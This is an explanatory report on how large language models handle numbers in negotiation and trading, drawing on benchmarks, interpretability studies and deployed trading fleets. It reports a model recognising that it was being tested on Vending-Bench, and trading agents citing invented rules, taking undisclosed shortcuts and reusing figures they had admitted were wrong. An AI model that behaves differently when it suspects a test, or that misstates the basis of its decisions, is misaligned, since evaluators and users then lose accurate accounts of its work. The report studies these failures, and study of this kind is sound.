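# Weaknesses of large language models in numerical reasoning, trading and negotiation, and what they mean for agents that act strategically

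## What an agent must calculate to trade or negotiate

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits, and produces an answer one token at a time. Current models usually write out some reasoning before answering. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly shows such a model a situation and carries out the action the model chooses. These agents now place orders, trade securities and haggle over prices for people and firms. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) counts more than 150 organisations that have adopted A2A, Google's standard for letting agents delegate to and negotiate with one another.

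Language models' strength in mathematics has not carried over evenly to the calculations that trading and negotiation require. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

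That same month Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, a test from the evaluation company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can by finding suppliers, ordering by email and setting prices. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. The rank is shaky evidence of inability, though, because Claude recognised the test, recalled the paper describing it, and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of it.

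Other recent models also earn very different sums in the same business. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), average final balances ranged from $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than the older Opus 5. This difference may be due to chance, since Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists Opus 5's average with a margin of ±$2,094.

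Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the model can try again until the checker passes it. There is no similar check on a bad offer to a supplier, who accepts it. The loss shows up weeks later in a bank balance, mixed with everything else that affected the balance.

### The agent's loop

Every agent repeats a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. The bargaining simulator in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) follows this loop. At each turn, the program gives the model a text containing its role, its price limit, a description of the item and every offer and message so far. The model writes private reasoning, then up to three tool calls, which are structured commands that the program can execute. It can make an offer at a stated price, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, or quit. The program carries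 out these commands and gives the other side its turn, and the model's next observation includes what the other side did. A negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

Bergemann and colleagues separate binding offers from conversation because nobody can calculate gains and losses without knowing whether a statement is an offer, a hint or a bluff. In free text, "I might manage 75" could be any of the three.

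*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the model itself keeps no state between calls. Any continuity comes from the agent's scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. At every turn, the model therefore has to find its own limit in the text again, find the latest offer in a growing history, and compare the two. It can get this comparison wrong in a later round even if it got it right earlier.

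### One sale, worked through

Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will take no less than 60, and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would still accept. The range from 60 to 100 is the bargaining zone. A sale at any price in this range creates a surplus of 40, the total gain over no deal, and the price determines how they split it. At 75, the buyer gains 25 and the seller 15. If the buyer's maximum is *b*, the seller's minimum is *s* and the price is *p*, the buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). Here that is 25/40, or 62.5%, and the seller gets the other 37.5%.

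At 105 the buyer would be 5 worse off than if they had walked away, so the deal would be irrational. In their formal game, Bergemann and colleagues set the payoff for such a deal at minus infinity rather than minus 5, which makes the limit absolute. If the numbers are swapped, so that the seller needs 100 and the buyer has only 60, there is no bargaining zone. Any price hurts at least one side, and the right outcome is no deal. Neither party sees the other's number, so neither knows at the start whether a bargaining zone exists.

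To work out what price a buyer and seller should reach, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100. Each secretly writes down a price, and the sale goes through only if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. If both write 75, a seller who asked for more would lose the sale and a gain of 15, and a buyer who bid less would lose a gain of 25, so 75 is an equilibrium. The same argument works for any other price between 60 and 100, so equilibrium alone does not determine the price.

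John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 does pick one, by requiring properties such as equal treatment of parties in equal positions. If both sides get nothing without a deal, the solution is the midpoint of the two reservation prices, which *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses as its benchmark. For the bicycle that is 80, so the buyer who pays 75 has done slightly better than an even split. Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same answer in 1982 from a game of alternating offers in which both sides lose something by delaying. Theory can also provide a benchmark for speed. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), equilibrium play ends in agreement within two rounds whenever a deal would create a gain, so a longer exchange counts as waste.

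These benchmarks assume a capable opponent. If the seller concedes too easily, a buyer who settles at the theoretically recommended price of 80 pays more than necessary.

### The separate tasks inside one decision

Even the bicycle sale needs several abilities at once. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys documented errors in each of these abilities, and many of its categories match a step in the sale.

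| Task | In the bicycle sale | Documented failures, from Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading quantities | Seeing that 75 lies between 60 and 100 | Miscounting; arithmetic that breaks down as numbers get longer |
| Valuing outcomes | Working out that 75 is worth 25 to the buyer and no deal is worth 0 | Errors when a story surrounds the arithmetic or adds irrelevant detail |
| Keeping to limits | Refusing 105 in round nine as firmly as in round one | Older information that interferes with newer updates; anchoring, the pull of an early number on later judgements |
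| Predicting others | Guessing the seller's 60 from its offers | Inferences about other minds that change with small changes in wording |
| Planning over rounds | Deciding how much to give away now, with several rounds left | Plans that lean too heavily on the latest events |

A trading agent must make much the same calculations, but about a market instead of a seller. It must read its position (how much of each asset it holds), compare buying with keeping the cash, and stay within a risk limit. To judge its results, it must also separate gains that come from a rising market from alpha, the part of a return that general market movements do not explain. In a negotiation among three or more parties, an agent must also work out which coalitions (subsets of parties acting together) could form against it.

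Song and colleagues sort the failures of language models into three groups. Fundamental failures stem from how developers build and train the models, so they appear across many tasks. Other failures are specific to one application. In robustness failures, a model answers correctly but changes its answer when somebody reorders the options or renames the characters. Song and colleagues also describe failures of composition, in which a model can do each part of a problem but not the whole. These may matter most for trading and bargaining, because an error in any part of a decision makes the decision wrong.

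The survey draws largely on GPT-4, o1-mini and other models of their time. It is a good guide to where errors are likely, but not to how often a model of late 2026 makes them.

### Having a skill and using it

A model asked whether 105 is more than 100 will almost certainly answer correctly. But correct answers to isolated questions like this don't show whether the model, with a limit of 100, would reject a price of 105 after eight rounds of friendly pressure. Researchers call the difference between knowing the right answer and acting on it the knowing-doing gap.

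The most careful measurement of this in a business setting is *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), in which an agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, including demand, supplier health and port congestion, change over time and leave noisy signs on a dashboard. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent must explain each order in writing, so Deb and Krishnan could grade its diagnosis separately from its decision. On their scale, a score of 0 matches the cost of a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores all the signs. A score of 1 matches a statistical program that sees the same dashboard as the agent but also knows the true probabilities behind it.

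Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each detected between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. But their scores were 0.49, 0.62, −0.23 and −0.13, respectively. The negative scores mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 paid more than they would have by following a rule that detected none of the problems.

Two runs show how this happens. In one, Sonnet 5 predicted port congestion. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, even though the congestion it had predicted was holding them up. The run cost $8,539, against $9,101 for the simple rule and $6,932 for the statistical program, so it scored 0.26 even with this mistake. In the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew goods in, and ordered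 80 units on top of 117 in transit, when customers wanted about 20 a week.

Sonnet 5 named the congestion, but to know what to do it also had to calculate that 104 units would arrive too late to help. The grading covers only the naming, so part of what looks like a failure to act on knowledge may be a failure to make that calculation. Deb and Krishnan also ran each model only once per scenario, with a single product, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the score of any one run.

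An older experiment reduces some of that doubt by making the model do the calculation first. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma2 27B a choice among options with unknown rewards. They had it apply a standard formula that scores each option by its average reward plus a bonus for having rarely been tried. The model got the values approximately right but then tended to pick the best option it had already tried, even when an untried one scored higher by its own calculation. According to Deb and Krishnan, the study found that the model gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions. Schmied and colleagues credit Paglieri and colleagues with observing this gap between calculation and choice earlier. Gemma2 is a small model by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

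Researchers have since looked inside models for the break between beliefs and actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, attribute bad actions to a wrong belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to act on sound beliefs and preferences. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases that they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in matrix games, a form of poker and a hidden-identity game. They decoded open models' estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from the models' internal activity. Acting optimally on those estimates would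 have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

Reasoning before acting helps a good deal. In the grid experiment, it cut the value lost by acting against the model's own decoded beliefs by about two fifths, from 0.467 to 0.268. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports a bigger change on tasks that require an outside tool. It measures how often a model correctly judges that it needs the tool but fails to call it, minus how often the reverse happens. The difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. But the agents in STOCKTAKE wrote out their reasons every week and still made expensive mistakes, so written reasoning doesn't guarantee good decisions in a long, complicated task.

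Some strategies are hard to carry out even for a model that has identified them. A poker player who always bluffs with the same hand becomes predictable, so the equilibrium strategy may be to bluff at random a certain fraction of the time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) argues that even when models have the right fraction, they often cannot make random choices that match it.

### How the claim of weakness arose

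The idea that LLMs are poor negotiators emerged in 2023 and 2024, and the early evidence was mixed. According to a review by Albayaydh and Zhao, Abdelnabi and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4-class models could reason meaningfully in multi-party negotiations without being given examples. But in 2024, Davidson and colleagues found that models frequently accepted offers worse than an available alternative, Xia and colleagues documented lapses under hostile bargaining tactics, and Bianchi and colleagues found that strategies varied little between models. A common explanation is that developers train models to be agreeable, which is a disadvantage for a buyer.

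Some of the measured weakness came from the software used to test the models. When Albayaydh and Zhao ran their own bargaining trials, their software at first failed to detect some agreements. After they corrected for this, one model's success rate in unstructured negotiation rose to about 97%, much closer to the 100% it reached under a formal protocol.

By 2025, models rarely accepted deals worse than their own limit under favourable conditions. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models of that year, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Where a bargaining zone existed, every model made irrational deals in fewer than 1% of cases when given a prompt that spelled out its limit and a routine for checking it. Where no zone existed, the results depended on the opponent. GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5%) when selling to o3, while o3 never did when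 selling to another copy of itself.

Newer models have since replaced all five. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the capability index of the research group Epoch AI in November 2026. Hong also gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard the group expects of its employees. Those tasks test research work rather than bargaining, so they are a poor guide to how either model would handle the bicycle sale, and so is an error rate measured on GPT-4.1.

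## How language models represent and compare numbers

An agent with a limit of 100 can refuse a price of 105 only if its model reads both numbers correctly, compares them, and writes an answer that agrees with the comparison. Researchers have found errors at each of these steps. Most studies of models' internals use small open models, because outsiders can't inspect closed ones such as GPT-5. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their closed models.

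### From digits to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and model families differ in how their tokenizers split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found strong signs that Claude Opus 4.1 also groups digits in threes and that Gemini 2.5 uses one token per digit.

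GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. It splits the price 1050 into "105" and "0", so the price starts with the same token as a price of 105. People group digits from the right, as in 1,050, and the comma makes the tokenizer do the same. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models calculate as well or better with commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers.

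The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of values learned in training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from its embedding in GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which helps with addition but not with deciding whether 117 is more than 98.

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 117 million parameters that differed only in how they encoded numbers. The model got 29.0% of multiplications exactly right with ordinary multi-digit tokens, 78.4% with single-digit tokens, and 97.8% with a new encoding that packs a whole number into one token. Much of this advantage depended on training that moved gradually from easy problems to hard ones. The pattern is less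 clear among frontier models. Bie and colleagues found that those with single-digit tokens more often misaligned numbers when adding them, though these models also differ in many other ways.

The best-known error of this kind is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A three-digit tokenizer splits the first number into "9", "." and "11", and the second into "9", "." and "9". The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) attributes the error to comparing the last tokens, since 11 is more than 9 even though 0.11 is less than 0.9. With single-digit tokens, the first digits that differ are 1 and 9, and comparing them gives the right answer.

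The way the tokenizer splits numbers may not be the only cause. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies the same error, with 9.8 and 9.11, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and hypothesizes that it depends on the prompt's format. The tokenizer splits the two numbers identically with or without "Q:" before the question, so if adding "Q:" changes the answer, something later in the model must contribute.

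Kreitner and colleagues found little sign of the error in eight frontier models of 2025, although Ni presents it as a current failure of leading models. Every model correctly picked the largest or smallest number from a short list at least 95.8% of the time. The models had more trouble saying which of several intervals a number fell into, a task much like checking that a price lies in the bargaining zone. Without written reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick was right 76.0% of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 81.4%; both are open models with hundreds of billions of parameters. With reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1 reached 99.8%.

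### The size of a number in the hidden layers

After the embeddings, the text passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral-7B. Each layer updates a list of values for every token, called the hidden state. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested whether these lists contain a number's size. They used linear probes, simple formulas that sit outside the model. A probe multiplies each value in the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

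log₂ *x* ≈ *w* · *h* + *b*

The researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the formula's result is as close as possible to the logarithm of the true number *x*. If this simple formula also works on numbers it was not fitted to, the layer contains the number's size in an easily readable form.

In Mistral-7B, the best probe had a median error of about 2.3% on synthetic questions and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. An error of 19% would turn 100 into 119 or 84. The lower figure makes the probe look more accurate than it is, because the probe had adapted to one rigid question format. A probe fitted to ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa.

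One question in the study is which is larger, 5.7×10² or 580. The first number is 570, so 580 is larger by 1.75%. Their base-2 logarithms are 9.155 and 9.180, a gap of 0.025, which is smaller than the 0.033 that a 2.3% error amounts to on this scale. Estimating each size separately and comparing the estimates would therefore often give the wrong order. Across the seven open models in the study, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other.

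A second kind of probe predicted which number in each pair was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question, without estimating the numbers' sizes. It was right for 93.5% to 98.9% of pairs, depending on the model. When the models answered in words, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | Answers, % correct | Ranking probe, % correct | Answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with the probe |
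|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The gap between the first two columns overstates how much information these models encode but don't express in their answers. The probes were trained on 8,000 solved questions, while the models had only one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, and the right answer in that example was also second. Swapping the order in the example made Llama-2-7B switch to the first number.

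Further training (fine-tuning) on the same 8,000 questions raised the average from 57.33% to 91.61%. Yuchi and colleagues then changed the training so that it also penalised errors by the ranking probe, which pushes the model to represent the comparison more clearly. This raised the average to 94.83%, 3.22 percentage points above ordinary fine-tuning, and removed more than a third of the remaining errors, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. These scores all come from the same narrow type of question, so they don't show that the models became better with numbers in general.

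These results don't carry over to larger models. GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, and nobody outside OpenAI can probe its hidden states. But GPT-4.1 and its smaller version scored only between 75% and 85% when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. The mixed notation caused this difficulty, since the models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation.

### Numbers with units

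Prices and quantities usually come with units, so a model has to combine two pieces of information before it can compare. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, use the example of 110 cm and 1.2 m. If *r* is the number and *s* the size of its unit, the first quantity is larger when

(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂) > 0

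In base-10 logarithms, the first bracket is +1.96 because 110 is much larger than 1.2, and the second is −2 because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer than 110 cm.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion, all without written reasoning. Accuracy was high when the sum was far from zero and dropped sharply near it. The errors suggest that the models combine two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, instead of converting both quantities to a common unit. These cues conflict exactly when the quantities are close.

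In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the direction of the two cues explained 76% of the variation in its preferences between close metric lengths, while the true difference in length explained 2%. Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the parts of the hidden state that matched the cues, and the model's answers shifted as the cues predicted. They didn't test models that reason at length, so the result isn't evidence that a frontier agent would confuse a price per kilogram with a price per pound.

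### Writing the answer

People add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a language model writes the answer from left to right, so its first digit must already account for carries from the columns to its right. In 275 + 128 = 403, the units column carries a 1, which brings the middle column to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10. A model that misses this carry will start its answer with 3 instead of 4.

Bie and colleagues call this a close carry error. They asked 2025 frontier models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Close carries and misaligned numbers accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 did better on lengths that were multiples of three, which its tokenizer splits without leaving a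 short group at the end. Real prices almost never have 20 digits, but trading involves harder operations than addition.

Kreitner and colleagues tested some of these operations on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications exactly right, using 21 tokens each. With maximal reasoning, it got 97.8% right but used an average of 8,749 tokens. Even at that setting, it got only 34.4% of the standard deviations of lists of two to five numbers exactly right. Traders use the standard deviation of returns as a basic measure of risk.

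An exact match to 15 digits is far stricter than any trader needs. On a score that gives partial credit, GPT-5's standard deviations were right to about the first 11 digits on average with maximal reasoning, but to only the first two or three with minimal reasoning, an error that could affect a trade.

### Choosing which numbers to use

A negotiating agent has to work out from the text which numbers matter and what to do with them, as in a school word problem. One problem in GSM8K, a well-known collection of these problems, concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18 a day.

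In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether models can still solve such problems after small changes. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, contains 50 versions of each of 100 problems, with new names and numbers. They also tried adding an irrelevant clause, such as a remark that five of the eggs are small. All 25 models did worse on the new versions, and the irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

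Later work has weakened the evidence from changed numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in 4 of those 8. They didn't retest the effect of irrelevant clauses.

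Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced how such a clause causes errors in Llama-3.3-70B. They found that the model solves a word problem in four stages: it strips away the story, chooses the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. In the egg problem, the second stage produces something like (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u*.

An irrelevant clause disrupts this second stage. The model might plan to subtract the five small eggs as well, and then calculate (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = $8, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong answer to the problem. The researchers identified 134 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that make the model less likely to use the clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of heads chosen at random.

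Stronger models seem to cope better with irrelevant information, but the evidence is thin. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses the same 100 problems, only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given irrelevant context. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy with two distractions, but those problems were in Bangla, which may have made them harder.

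Ni tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic in 2026, but without irrelevant clauses. GPT-5.4 solved 96.8% of the problems with changed numbers and 94.3% of a harder set, in which an added clause requires one more step of calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the first set and 85.5% on the harder one. A higher score on the harder set is odd, so Claude's two scores may partly reflect how it formatted its answers. All of these tests are older than the leading models of November 2026.

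In a negotiation, a number can also mislead without entering any calculation, as when an opening offer anchors the final price.

### What reasoning and code repair

Written reasoning mainly helps with procedures, because the model can line up digits, record carries and keep intermediate results. Ni compared Gemini 3's minimal and high reasoning settings on basic number tasks. On numbers longer than the usual range, exact accuracy rose from 63.4% with the minimal setting to 85.0% with the high one. Accuracy improved by 28.7 percentage points on tasks that require carrying out a procedure and by 9.3 on tasks that require reading or comparing numbers. But on numbers of ordinary length, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. The high setting also used 21 times as many tokens.

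Running code removes most of the remaining arithmetic errors. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution added long numbers far more reliably than any model without it. It still failed when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. In the small open models that Długosz and colleagues retested, errors no longer increased with the size of the numbers when the prompt asked for a Python function instead of a worked answer.

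Code can't correct a bad choice of inputs. Suppose the seller offers the bicycle for 75 plus 30 for delivery, and the buyer's limit is 100. An agent that runs a program to check whether 75 is below 100 will get the right answer and accept a deal that costs 105. An external check on the agent's arithmetic would also miss the mistake, unless it used the full cost.

Skill with isolated calculations is also a poor guide to how well a model handles numbers in context. In Ni's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on isolated number tasks of ordinary length, 82.2% to 76.6%. But GPT-5.4 led 84.8% to 73.2% when the arithmetic was embedded in a passage of text, and 98.3% to 33.9% on questions about lists of numbers. This matters for trading agents, which often receive prices as long tables of text, though some get charts instead.

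### How small error rates add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *q* and errors are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *qⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of 50 correct steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9%, it is about 95%. An agent that takes five steps a round, such as reading an offer or calculating a reply, takes 50 steps in a ten-round negotiation.

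Assuming independence is roughly right for some kinds of error. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors in long additions often followed this formula, most closely in Gemma 3 27B. The assumption is less plausible in bargaining, because a model that misreads a unit in one round will probably misread it in the next, so its errors cluster. At the same average error rate, more than 61% of negotiations would then be free of errors, but the rest would each contain several.

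The consequences of an error also depend on when it happens. A model that misreads an offer in round three can recover by reading it correctly in round four, unless it has already made a binding offer or accepted a price.

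## How trading agents turn market data into orders

A trading agent repeatedly reads market data and decides whether to place an order. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 13 models a simulated account of 1 million yuan and had them trade ten Shanghai stocks from March to June 2026. Three times a day, the program took a snapshot of the available prices, news and company announcements. The model could take up to 30 steps to look up details, such as technical indicators or its own cash balance. It then bought, sold or did nothing, and wrote a report explaining its decision.

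To turn this information into an order, an agent has to choose an asset, decide whether to buy or sell it, and set an amount it can afford. Later, it has to decide when to close the position. The exchange executes any valid order, even if the agent made a mistake at one of these steps.

### Reading prices as text or charts

The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes agents that take in news, price and volume series, or combinations such as text with charts. In *LLM Knows Geometry Better than Algebra* (2025), Ma, Du and colleagues tested whether charts help. In their simulated market, Agent Trading Arena, at least nine agents trade three invented stocks. Prices depend only on the agents' bids and offers, so a model can't profit from remembering real share prices. Stocks pay dividends, and a daily charge on wealth discourages agents from holding idle cash. Ma and colleagues call the game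 zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is another's loss, although dividends also add money and the charge removes it.

In each market, one agent saw only charts, another saw charts and text, and the rest saw only text. In some runs, the agents reviewed their trades each day and revised their strategies, which the researchers call reflection. The table shows total returns.

| Model | Reflection | Text only | Charts only | Both |
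|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 13.0% | 17.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 33.7% | 35.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 14.3% | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Yes | 29.5% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Charts alone beat text alone by 2.1 to 7.6 percentage points, and charts and text together beat text alone by 9.6 to 14.0. According to Ma and colleagues, models that read prices as text focused too much on individual and recent values and missed longer trends. However, each chart condition had only one agent per market, so luck could explain part of the difference. The model mattered at least as much as the format. Without reflection, Qwen-2.5 earned 30.4% from text alone, more than GPT-4o earned from text and charts together.

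Later work supports the finding that models read data better from charts than from numbers, but doesn't confirm the size of the trading gains. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) found that all four models it tested answered questions about heart recordings more accurately with plots than with numbers, by 1.5 to 7.6 points. *KairosVL* (2026) found a consistent advantage for images with commercial models too. However, *TSRouter* (2026) describes a case in which two models read a trend correctly from a plot but got it wrong when they also received the numbers. In Agent Trading Arena, by contrast, agents with both formats did best.

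A model that can read a price chart may still forecast poorly. In *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast returns over 30 trading days from price charts. Most did well only when prices were rising or falling persistently, but the market moved sideways on 68% of the days in the data.

### Turning facts into a judgement

An agent can also make mistakes between reading the data and deciding what they mean. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) catalogued these errors in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index from 0 to 1. Some prompts let the model choose the method, while others gave it a formula with weights for measures such as the price-to-earnings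 ratio and recent news.

Some errors were in the data the models used. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of those of the unrelated Amadeus IT Group. Another combined earnings for 2025 with a share price from 2024. Other errors were in interpretation, such as treating a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign. A low ratio may mean that the stock is cheap, so an agent could mistake a reason to buy for a reason to sell.

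Models also made calculation errors. One gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56, and some averages fell outside the range of the two numbers being averaged. When asked for a correction, models sometimes acknowledged that a figure was wrong and then kept using it. Some models took shortcuts without saying so. For example, one gave every bank a default score of 0.85.

These errors could change which stocks entered the portfolio, since the researchers bought the five with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk don't report how common each mistake is, because the rates would depend heavily on the prompt and model. They saw fewer mistakes as the models improved, but all the main kinds still occurred in January 2026.

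### Two fleets of deployed agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of how trading agents behave in use, covering two fleets over about six months.

- **DX Terminal Pro** ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Its 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 12 memecoins, tokens whose price rests mostly on popularity. All of them used the model Qwen3-235B.
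- **DXAP** had 500 to 599 agents between June and August 2026, most of them using qwen3.7-plus. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and let traders borrow to enlarge their positions. Most agents traded simulated money at live prices.

In both fleets, users wrote a strategy in words and set five sliders, including risk tolerance and trading frequency.

The researchers work for DX Research Group, which built both systems, and outsiders can see only summaries of much of the data. The group's main conclusion is that the software around a model affects trading more than the model does, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it builds such software. But it also reports that the second fleet lost money, and it retracted three of its earlier findings.

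Agents in both fleets acted on false information. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of decisions to sell in tests before the first launch cited invented rules, such as "Rule A". Changes to the prompt cut this to 3%. But after the launch, fabrications still affected 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, as well as 41% to 54% of decisions not to trade. In the second fleet, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and it still cited that strategy three weeks after the deletion.

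### Choosing an asset and a direction

An agent's trades depend partly on which assets its prompt displays. The second fleet's prompts listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. These nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, but would have accounted for 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random.

Agents might have chosen the listed assets because they were better choices. Barton and colleagues' strongest evidence that the list itself influenced agents comes from comparing the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which just missed it. The two were in similar market conditions, but agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth only 160 times. The researchers estimate that being listed made an agent 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset.

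A token's name can also affect whether a model chooses it. Barton and colleagues report another experiment that swapped names between tokens while keeping the market data the same. Models chose tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited only the data.

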